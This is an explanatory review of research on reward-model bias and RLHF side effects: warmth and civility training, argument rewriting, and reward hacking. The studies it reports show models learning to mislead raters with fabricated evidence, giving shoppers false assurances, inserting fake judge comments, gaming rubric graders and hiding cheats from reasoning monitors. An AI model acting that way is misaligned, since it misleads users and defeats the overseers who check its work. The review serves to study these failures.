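| Chance of stating more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed the problem.

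Hedging may explain part of the shift. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes up about ten tokens, so the largest penalty deducts roughly 0.8 points for it. The reward model already gave hedges lower scores, so both the penalty and the reward model pushed training towards dropping them.

A length penalty could also encourage agreement. The paper examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, presumably because telling someone tactfully that they behaved badly takes more words. But in the training runs, the penalty produced no clear change in sycophancy.

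*Reward Bias Substitution* mentions politeness among the features that may be correlated with length and hedging. The same problem could therefore arise if a developer penalised courtesy to prevent laundering. If the penalty counted hedges as courtesy, it would encourage the model to sound more certain, which could make its weak arguments more misleading.

The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the starting model. The test results are identical, but the outcome of training ranges from a clean success to a loss of quality. Training depends on the answers the model itself writes, which may differ from those in the test.

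One published correction reduced the average correlation between length and score across a whole set of answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The paper reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough information to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. The paper recommends using the corrected reward model to train a model briefly, or to choose among a model's answers, and then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

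### From biased scores to trained models

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found less dependence on wording than these tests might suggest. Each of their 2,830 pairs has one answer that meets a particular user's needs and one that avoids them, and people rated both kinds highly for accuracy. A language model then paraphrased every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The changes in six reward models' accuracy ranged from −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points, within the margin of error.

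This is good evidence that these reward models weren't relying on particular phrases. It is weak evidence about courtesy, because a paraphrase of a courteous answer is normally still courteous. Individual choices could also have changed in ways that cancelled out, leaving accuracy stable. And the better and worse answers in the original pairs still differed in style. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" could pick the better answer 61–65% of the time after training on similar pairs, while the reward models did so 60–68% of the time.

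Even a clear bias in a reward model may have no effect on the model it trains. *Reward Bias Substitution* used the same Skywork reward model that preferred confident wrong answers in Fein and colleagues' test, and without a length penalty, the trained model didn't become more confident. Perhaps the trained model seldom hedged to begin with, or other differences between its answers affected the score more. Tests like RM-Bench count how often the better answer scores higher but not by how much, and training depends on the size of the gap.

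There is some evidence that chatbots pick up style bias from the reward models used to train them. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and found that those with higher hard accuracy in chat had produced chatbots whose ratings depended less on style, though four is too few to establish a pattern. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the trained models' performance was 0.55, which could still be chance (p = 0.07).

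Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train the same small chatbot, then measured how well its answers met users' needs. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the test pairs, about 54%, produced the second-best chatbot, almost level with the best. Another scored 66% but produced a chatbot that did worse than before training. They had set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so training could exploit any flaw in the reward models' scores, including flaws the test pairs didn't expose.

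## Experiments that train models to write civilly or warmly

In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) used a reward for civility to train a model that rewrites inappropriate arguments from online debates. The model was meant to help forum moderators and is much like the politeness check that Whinston proposed. It had only about seven billion parameters and is far behind the models of 2026, but the experiment remains the closest test of what civility training does to arguments.

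### A reward for civility and similarity

The researchers started with a version of Meta's LLaMA that could follow instructions and trained it on about 35,500 arguments that a classifier had marked as inappropriate. For each rewrite y, the model received the reward

α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Similarity measures how close the rewrite is to the original, with 1 for an exact copy. Appropriateness is a classifier's score for how acceptable the rewrite would be in a debate. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it was weak here, with β at about 0.0019. In theory, if one rewrite scored just 0.01 higher than another on the other two terms, training would multiply the odds of the model choosing it over the other by more than 200. Real training stops well before that point, but the pressure to raise those two terms was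 still strong.

Appropriateness covers more than politeness. An argument is inappropriate if its emotions are deceptive or too intense, if the writer isn't serious or isn't open to other views, if the meaning or reasoning is hard to follow, or if the spelling is very bad. When an existing tool that only makes text more polite rewrote the arguments, the classifier rated just 32% of them appropriate. The experiment therefore tests a broad civility norm, and some of the reward is for clarity.

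But clear reasoning can still be wrong, as it is in the turmeric post. Suppose the laundered and repaired versions of that post both score 0.9 for appropriateness. The laundered version keeps the claim that one recovery "proves they work", so it might score 0.8 for similarity. The repaired version changes that claim and might score 0.6. If the two measures have equal weight, the reward is 0.85 for laundering and 0.75 for repair. If only appropriateness counts, the two versions tie. The similarity term is meant to stop the model from attributing claims to people that they didn't make, but it also penalises the model for correcting a bad inference.

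### Civil rewrites that lose the meaning

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four policies that weighted the terms differently. The table identifies the policies by name because the weights listed in the paper don't fit its formula. Under the formula, a weight of 1 would reward similarity alone, and no policy did that. The table also includes the starting model, which was only prompted for a more appropriate version with minimal changes, and rewrites by five people hired for the purpose. The raters' scores are out of 5, and rank 1 is the best of six.

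| Source of the rewrite | Judged appropriate by classifier | Similarity | Raters: appropriate | Raters: keeps meaning | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 96% | 0.253 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Mostly appropriateness | 93% | 0.359 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Equal weights | 83% | 0.471 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Mostly similarity | 37% | 0.808 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Prompt only | 62% | 0.620 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
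| Human writers | 77% | 0.391 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

The more a policy's reward depended on appropriateness, the less of the original argument survived. Training with equal weights on appropriateness and similarity raised the classifier's pass rate from 62% to 83%, but raters thought the outputs slightly less appropriate than the starting model's and worse at keeping the meaning. The pass rates probably overstate the gain in civility, because the classifiers used for testing were closely related to the one that supplied the reward. Human writers changed the wording a great deal, as their low similarity shows, yet raters thought they kept more of the meaning than any trained policy except the one rewarded mostly for similarity.

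For the ranking, raters acted as moderators. They saw the original argument with two rewrites and chose the rewrite better suited to a debate. Their instructions listed keeping the original meaning as one mark of a good rewrite. They still ranked the appropriateness-only policy first, well ahead of the human writers, although it received the lowest rating for keeping the meaning. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a correlation of 0.31, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking was large.

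If a developer used these choices as preference data, the reward model would learn to give the highest scores to the rewrites that were least faithful to the original arguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that the choices reflect the reader's point of view. The people who wrote the arguments might have ranked the rewrites very differently.

### Laundered, repaired or replaced

One argument in the test set is that television is better than books because "only tv can bring u live news", which books don't have, and because TV is also educational. Both reasons are obviously faulty, since radio and websites carry live news too, and books are also educational.

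The appropriateness-only policy produced two smooth sentences, in which television is "a great source of news and information" because of its live coverage and also has many educational programmes that can expand your knowledge. The false "only" is gone, which is a small improvement. The point about education has the same fault as before but sounds more considered, so a reader might well find it more persuasive. The comparison with books is also gone, so the rewrite makes a pleasant case for watching television but no longer supports the claim under debate. The mostly-appropriateness policy went further and praised computers as more versatile than TVs.

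A clearer case of laundering comes from a debate about whether Bush administration officials should stand trial for war crimes. The original argument is angry, calls Bush a "dumb Texan" and dates Hitler's invasion of Poland to 1932 instead of 1939. All five machine rewrites keep the wrong date. In the appropriateness-only version, it appears in a measured paragraph about international cooperation that no longer mentions Bush. The paragraph also says that justice must be served, "as happened with the German and British leaders". The original demanded a trial for Tony Blair, and the rewrite wrongly implies that something like it took place. The new tone makes both errors sound like the work of a calmer and better-informed writer.

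Some rewrites changed the argument's position. In a debate on abortion, one policy turned an argument against it into a statement that the decision should be left to the mother. The appropriateness-only policy turned the same argument into a neutral call for consultation and medical advice. Raters also noted such changes in their comments. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe them as rare and say they mostly affected short arguments, which gave the model little content to work with. Sometimes the model changed the position by replacing a single word, such as "not" with "is". In other cases it added counterarguments and concluded that every view deserved consideration.

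The definition of appropriateness probably encourages this kind of neutrality. A writer who seems closed to other people's arguments loses points, and the easiest way for a model to seem open is to stop taking a side. This is a different danger from laundering. A forum that used the appropriateness-only policy might have fewer bad arguments, but it might also have fewer arguments of any kind and credit more people with opinions they don't hold.

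The published examples are too few to show how often each outcome occurred. Nobody scored the arguments for soundness before and after rewriting, or tested whether readers found the rewrites more convincing. The high ranks show that raters thought the rewrites suited a debate, not that the rewrites persuaded them.

### Rewarding small edits

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent such changes of meaning. In one of their examples, the 2024 equal-weights policy rewrote the one-word contribution "yes!" as a sentence about children's lack of exercise and unhealthy diets, adding an argument the writer hadn't made.

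Their new model, based on the newer Llama 3.1, proposes separate edits that an author can accept or reject one by one. Each edit has to pass three tests:

- The edited sentence must stay close in meaning to the sentence it replaces. The threshold is low enough to admit 99% of the human edits in a large collection from Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers.
- The edit must not make the sentence less fluent.
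- The pattern of added, deleted and replaced words must resemble what human editors do.

Half the reward is the share of edits that pass all three tests. The other half is the appropriateness of the argument after applying only the passing edits. The researchers also tried feeding the edited argument back to the model, for up to 11 rounds in total.

| Method | Judged appropriate by classifier | Similarity |
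|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompt only | 40% | 0.707 |
| Trained on appropriateness only | 90% | 0.326 |
| Trained on edits, one round | 42% | 0.742 |
| Trained on edits, 11 rounds | 66% | 0.499 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 62% | 0.630 |

The appropriateness-only row repeats the 2024 result with a newer model and a different training algorithm, which makes it less likely that the loss of meaning was specific to the first experiment. The pass rates aren't comparable between the two papers. When the researchers re-scored the 2024 appropriateness-only policy, it passed 72% of the time instead of 96%, and they attribute such differences to formatting. If that is the whole explanation, the classifier's scores depend heavily on formatting, which has little to do with civility.

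One round of edits kept most of the original but made few arguments acceptable. Eleven rounds improved civility much more, but the meaning drifted, even though most individual edits stayed close to the sentence they changed. The test compares each edit with the current sentence, which earlier rounds may already have altered, so small changes can add up. In the turmeric post, successive edits might correct an overclaim by changing "proves they work" to "shows they help" and then to "suggests they may help". They might equally change "my aunt" to "people I know" and then to "many people", which would misreport one person's recovery as many people's.

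Raters again preferred the heavily edited version, ranking the 11-round version first 82% of the time in comparisons of 100 arguments. The 2024 equal-weights policy changed the originals even more but came last in 72% of cases, so raters weren't simply rewarding change. The comparison left out human rewrites and the 2024 favourite, so it can't show whether careful editing beats either.

The GPT-5 row is the most relevant to laundering. With no special training, GPT-5 made nearly as many arguments acceptable as 11 rounds of editing did, and kept noticeably more of the original. Stronger models may therefore be better at making an argument civil without altering it, which helps an author whether or not the argument is sound. Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that authors review every edit, partly because automatic rewriting could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking.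 This review protects authors from having their meaning changed, but it doesn't protect readers from an author who accepts any edit that makes a weak argument look better.

These experiments rewarded a model for rewriting existing arguments. Training that only penalises detected toxicity mostly produces harmless text. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that punishing rudeness alone teaches a model to express the same harm politely.

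A small Google training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning offers a parallel, though not evidence about politeness. Terms associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

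### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training a chatbot to be friendlier affects its own answers, whereas the rewriting experiments had a model change the tone of an argument it was given. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites this experiment as one that used no ratings, so any change in accuracy can't come from raters who preferred pleasant mistakes during this training.

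The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. GPT-4o's instructions were to show empathy, validate the user's feelings, use "we" and write as if to a trusted friend, while keeping all facts unchanged and adding little length. This style offers approval, as politeness often does, but it is informal and intimate, quite unlike the hedged courtesy of a careful forum post.

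They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. Before and after training, they tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and they checked its marks against those of human markers.

Error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in general knowledge. The average effect was 7.4 points. All four tests' averages are below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The effect also depended on what the user's message contained besides the question.

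| Added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The results for wrong beliefs are consistent with warmth making a model reluctant to contradict people. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. But this reluctance can't explain all the errors, because the warm models also made more mistakes on general knowledge questions where the user had expressed no opinion.

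### Whether warmth caused the errors

Almost any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and school maths, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The training therefore hadn't caused a general loss of ability. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

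In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and they made fewer errors than the warm models throughout. The researchers also instructed three models to be warm instead of training them. Accuracy often fell too, though less consistently, with drops of up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

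These checks are strong evidence that something about the warm replies caused the errors, but they don't establish that tone alone did. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction to comfort or validate the user, the models may have learned from changes in content as well as wording. The argument-rewriting experiments give some reason to suspect this, because even the model told to make minimal changes did not fully preserve the meaning. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

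Their explanation is that people often soften or withhold the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language and accommodating content occur together in the text that models learn from. This is the same skewed start as in the turmeric example, with warmth in place of courtesy. The rise in errors is indirect evidence that the skew exists, at least for warmth and in these five models. The comparison is loose, though, because the theory describes training with a reward and this experiment trained on examples.

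The warm models mostly replaced correct claims with false ones, which isn't laundering, though the two can look alike to a reader. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page for the project, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example in which a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say that it can't. A warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack", a friendly phrase that makes a dangerous myth sound somewhat respectable. But the experiment measured only whether answers were right, not whether their warmth made readers more likely to believe the wrong ones.

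The published title replaces the preprint's "makes them less reliable" with the more cautious "can reduce accuracy". The caution is reasonable because all five models date from 2024, and commercial developers use more elaborate training that may reward accuracy alongside warmth. The tests also have clear right answers, which most requests for personal advice don't.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two remedies but didn't test them. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train models on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. The repaired turmeric post is a small example of such disagreement.

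## Experiments that train models for human approval

In the experiments on civility and warmth, researchers chose a tone and trained models to produce it. When developers train on human ratings instead, the model learns whatever wins the raters' approval, which may be courtesy, confidence, invented evidence or a correct answer. Several experiments have tested whether this training makes bad answers more convincing, but none of them rewarded politeness itself or measured it separately.

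### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. Training directly uses a proxy reward rather than either of these. The proxy is an automatic estimate of what people would say, and it may overlook the same faults that hurried people do.

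The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the reading task, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for it. In the programming task, a model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every benchmark test for its problem, 34 on average. Both models had about seven billion parameters.

For reading, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate training runs, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

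Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements, and neither knew which model had written each answer or program.

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
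|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct after training. The last column shows the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 for programming. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, raters of the trained model did worse than chance.

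Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the training run, made more errors when judging the model after RLHF. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Before training, many of the model's wrong arguments were easy to spot. In some, it defended one answer but ended up supporting the other, and in others it cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent. It quoted the passage selectively, invented evidence that seemed to fit, or used causal fallacies too subtle for raters to notice in three minutes.

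One question asked what would happen if institutions redirected money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more funds. The original model gave a loose argument that publishers could spend their subscription income on other things. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from economic studies, including a figure of $1.7 billion a year in gains for the British economy. A rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues describe the evidence as fabricated, but even real figures about the whole economy would be weak evidence about publishers' income.

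The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass every test the rater wrote. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped reading the code and relied on their tests. In one pair, the trained model's program fooled the rater and the original's did not, although the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

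Some of this resembles laundering, because a tidier argument makes the same wrong conclusion harder to notice. Inventing statistics goes further because it changes the reasons as well as the wording. The published examples are plain and assertive, with no visible courtesy.

### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward it only for sounding right.

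The model in training also received very little of each passage. The code cut passages off after roughly 480 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it rated 86–88% of them insufficient.

Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the trained model's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

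A model that can't find the answer has to guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. It still had to argue for its guess, and a reward model without access to the passage could not penalise an invented quotation.

They then gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. In the reward model's prompts, they marked which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

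To find out how much the passage mattered, they took it away from the reward model again and shortened it for the model in training, while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the model was no longer exploiting the reward. This result is ambiguous, because Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rises without a rise in accuracy, and a rising reward with nearly flat accuracy is compatible with that. Testing whether the wrong answers had become more convincing would require human raters.

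Chandna and colleagues used no human raters and retrained only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. For programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense programs that raters had found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test this.

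The original authors replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters don't have full information either. They have a point about raters, who at an ordinary reading speed can get through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But a rater who has the passage can look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not. They also didn't explain in their reply why a developer would hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

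Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, and the results suggest that the missing text isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the proxies. On the reading task, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing and often left raters unsure. If the models saw the same shortened passages, they must have learned something about the right answers anyway, perhaps from how the options were worded. Arguments became much more persuasive only when training rewarded persuasion.

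People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the replication casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The reading experiment is better understood as an extreme case in which nothing in the training process can check the answer, so training can only reward a plausible argument. A question about ethics or a family remedy may be closer to that case than a reading test with the text attached.

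### A shop assistant that says yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLHF makes models indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense. The main experiment is set in an imaginary online shop. A customer can see the prices of three products and asks which of them has a particular feature. The chatbot can also see a list of each product's features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the list marked the feature as present, marked it as absent or left it out. They chose the cheapest because a customer would be happiest to hear that it was suitable.

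The researchers compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the newer model, Llama-3-8b, said that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Feature according to the list | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. After training, it gave false assurances 79.1% of the time when the feature was unknown and 70.9% of the time when it was absent.

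In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Of the three models listed, the two more expensive ones have a HEPA filter, and the list doesn't specify the cheapest one's filter. Before RLHF, the chatbot named the two suitable models and gave the price of the cheaper one. After RLHF, it recommended the cheapest model as one that "may meet your requirement" and called it a popular choice. In this case, RLHF made the chatbot less candid but no more polite, since both replies are friendly and the honest one begins "I'd be happy to help you with that."

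The trained model hadn't simply forgotten which products had the feature. Liang and colleagues asked it directly whether a product had the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They found that RLHF changed what the model told customers much more than it changed these beliefs. They summarise the connection between the two in a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

r = (m₁ − m₀)/s × √(q(1 − q))

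Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The model's average belief is m₁ when it claims a statement is true and m₀ when it claims a statement is false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is s, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a chatbot gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that four products have a feature. The table shows the index for three sets of claims it might make to a customer.

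| Claims about the four products | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The honest chatbot in the top row and the consistent liar in the bottom row both score near zero on the index because their claims depend on their beliefs. The chatbot in the middle row scores high because its claims depend little on its beliefs. In the shop experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

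The index can't be calculated if the chatbot says yes to all four products, because r is undefined without any "no" claims to compare. Yet a chatbot that reassures every customer is the clearest example of the behaviour the index is meant to measure.

Some of the published figures also don't fit the formula. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the formula gives 0.52 for that correlation. The other published pairs have the same mismatch, and a misplaced decimal point in the correlations would explain it. The rates of false assurance don't depend on the index, so they are the stronger evidence.

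### Vague, flowery and selectively true

Liang and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for four kinds of misleading language:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent wording that adds nothing, such as a car that combines "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering is making true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid commitment, as in "studies suggest" that a product "may" help.
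- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

Paltering is probably the closest to laundering, because every sentence can be true and courteous while the overall impression is false. Weasel words overlap with politeness because both include hedges. The judge's instructions give "might" and "could" as examples of weasel words, so the judge might mark down the repaired turmeric post for its most honest sentence, which says that the aunt's recovery "could be chance".

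All four kinds became more common after RLHF. The table shows the increases for Llama-3-8b in the shop, in a set of 2,400 scenarios where the chatbot gives advice or sells something, and on political prompts.

| Kind of language | Shop | Advice and sales | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
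| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop, where the training hadn't rewarded the model for pleasing a customer in the same situation.

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of language reduced the benefit shoppers got from their purchases. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed at about 0.5. Weasel words did a little harm before training and no detectable harm afterwards, and empty rhetoric did none in either case. Shoppers were therefore harmed by what the chatbot left out or made up, while vague and flowery wording made little difference by itself, which is some evidence against blaming style.

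The labels are not very reliable, though. In a check with 1,200 people, ten people judged whether each response contained a given kind of language. Liang and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70–90% of the time, but that verdict is weak evidence when people barely agree. In a second check, about nine in ten people accepted the judge's verdicts after reading its reasons, which may have swayed them.

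Low agreement matters less for the false assurances. The researchers set the products' features themselves, so the AI judge only had to decide what the chatbot had claimed about them.

A bigger reason for caution is that the reward measures customers' satisfaction at the end of the chat. A customer who has just heard that the cheapest vacuum cleaner may be suitable is satisfied until it arrives with the wrong filter, so training rewards that answer. Training on the customer's satisfaction a month later might not reward it. Commercial developers also use many other kinds of training data, so the increase from 20.9% to 84.5% is a poor guide to how much RLHF changes their chatbots.

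A chatbot can also present weak evidence graciously because its instructions tell it to sell. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3-mini had to recommend an immunity supplement that nobody had fully tested. When a user asked whether it would recommend the product, it offered anecdotal evidence, saying the supplement had "already made a positive difference" for many users, and then politely disclosed the lack of testing. This shows that a capable model can make a weak argument politely, but not that RLHF taught it to. Telling models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's made all four kinds of language more common without any further training.

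The political results raise a similar difficulty. Liang and colleagues tested five larger models, without a comparison from before RLHF. Weasel words were the most common of the four kinds. On questions of political opinion, they appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. On conspiracy theories raised in bad faith, GPT-4o-mini used them 91% of the time. Adding a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to the prompt raised Llama-3.3-70b's rate of empty rhetoric from 4% to 36% and its rate of paltering from 0% to 19%.

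A vague answer to a political question may be fair. "Some economists think so" can accurately summarize a dispute about taxes, but "some people think so" gives a baseless conspiracy theory too much credit. The percentages include both as weasel words, the label on which people agreed least.

### Larger models and weaker judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a similar test on a more capable model. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems. The reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

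The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the reward came instead from a program that compared the answers with the correct ones, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The model trained for the judge's approval began to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

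Kenton and colleagues also had the model act as a critic that earned rewards for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With this debate setup, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. But the critic could mislead the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and used capitals and bold text. When the model could reply to the critic, its replies also used capitals and bold text, and added accusations.

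This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training for approval always leads to courtesy. The model learned whatever worked on this judge, including shouting. Human raters may well dislike shouting, in which case a reward based on their choices would favour smoother methods.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, as raters do for preference data. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

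*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined whether training makes OpenAI's o3 prioritize its grader's preferences over its users'. The researchers took versions of the model from a training run without safety training, trained copies of each on documents that gave opposite accounts of what graders prefer, and compared how the copies behaved. The models tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, and on some coding and alignment tasks this tendency grew during the run. Such a model might be courteous or blunt depending on which its training suggested graders prefer.

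### Detailed answers that get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics, or checklists, to train models to answer medical and scientific questions, which are closer to everyday advice than competition maths is. An AI grader marked which items each answer met, and the reward was the share marked as met, weighted by importance.

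With a weak grader, a growing share of the model's newly earned ticks were undeserved. In medicine, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of them early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader's typical mistakes included accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for a claim the answer never quite made.

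Even with the strong grader, the medical answers got worse in most respects. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows the average changes in their ratings without the checklist, on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
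| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists are lopsided. About 90% of their weight goes to things an answer should include, such as facts, safety warnings and formatting. Less than 9% goes to checking that claims are true or keeping undesirable material out. A model can therefore earn points for telling the niece to consult a doctor and listing six properties of turmeric, and lose almost nothing if two are false. This is a correlation, and other AI models judged the quality, but it shows how an answer can become less accurate while looking more thorough and responsible.

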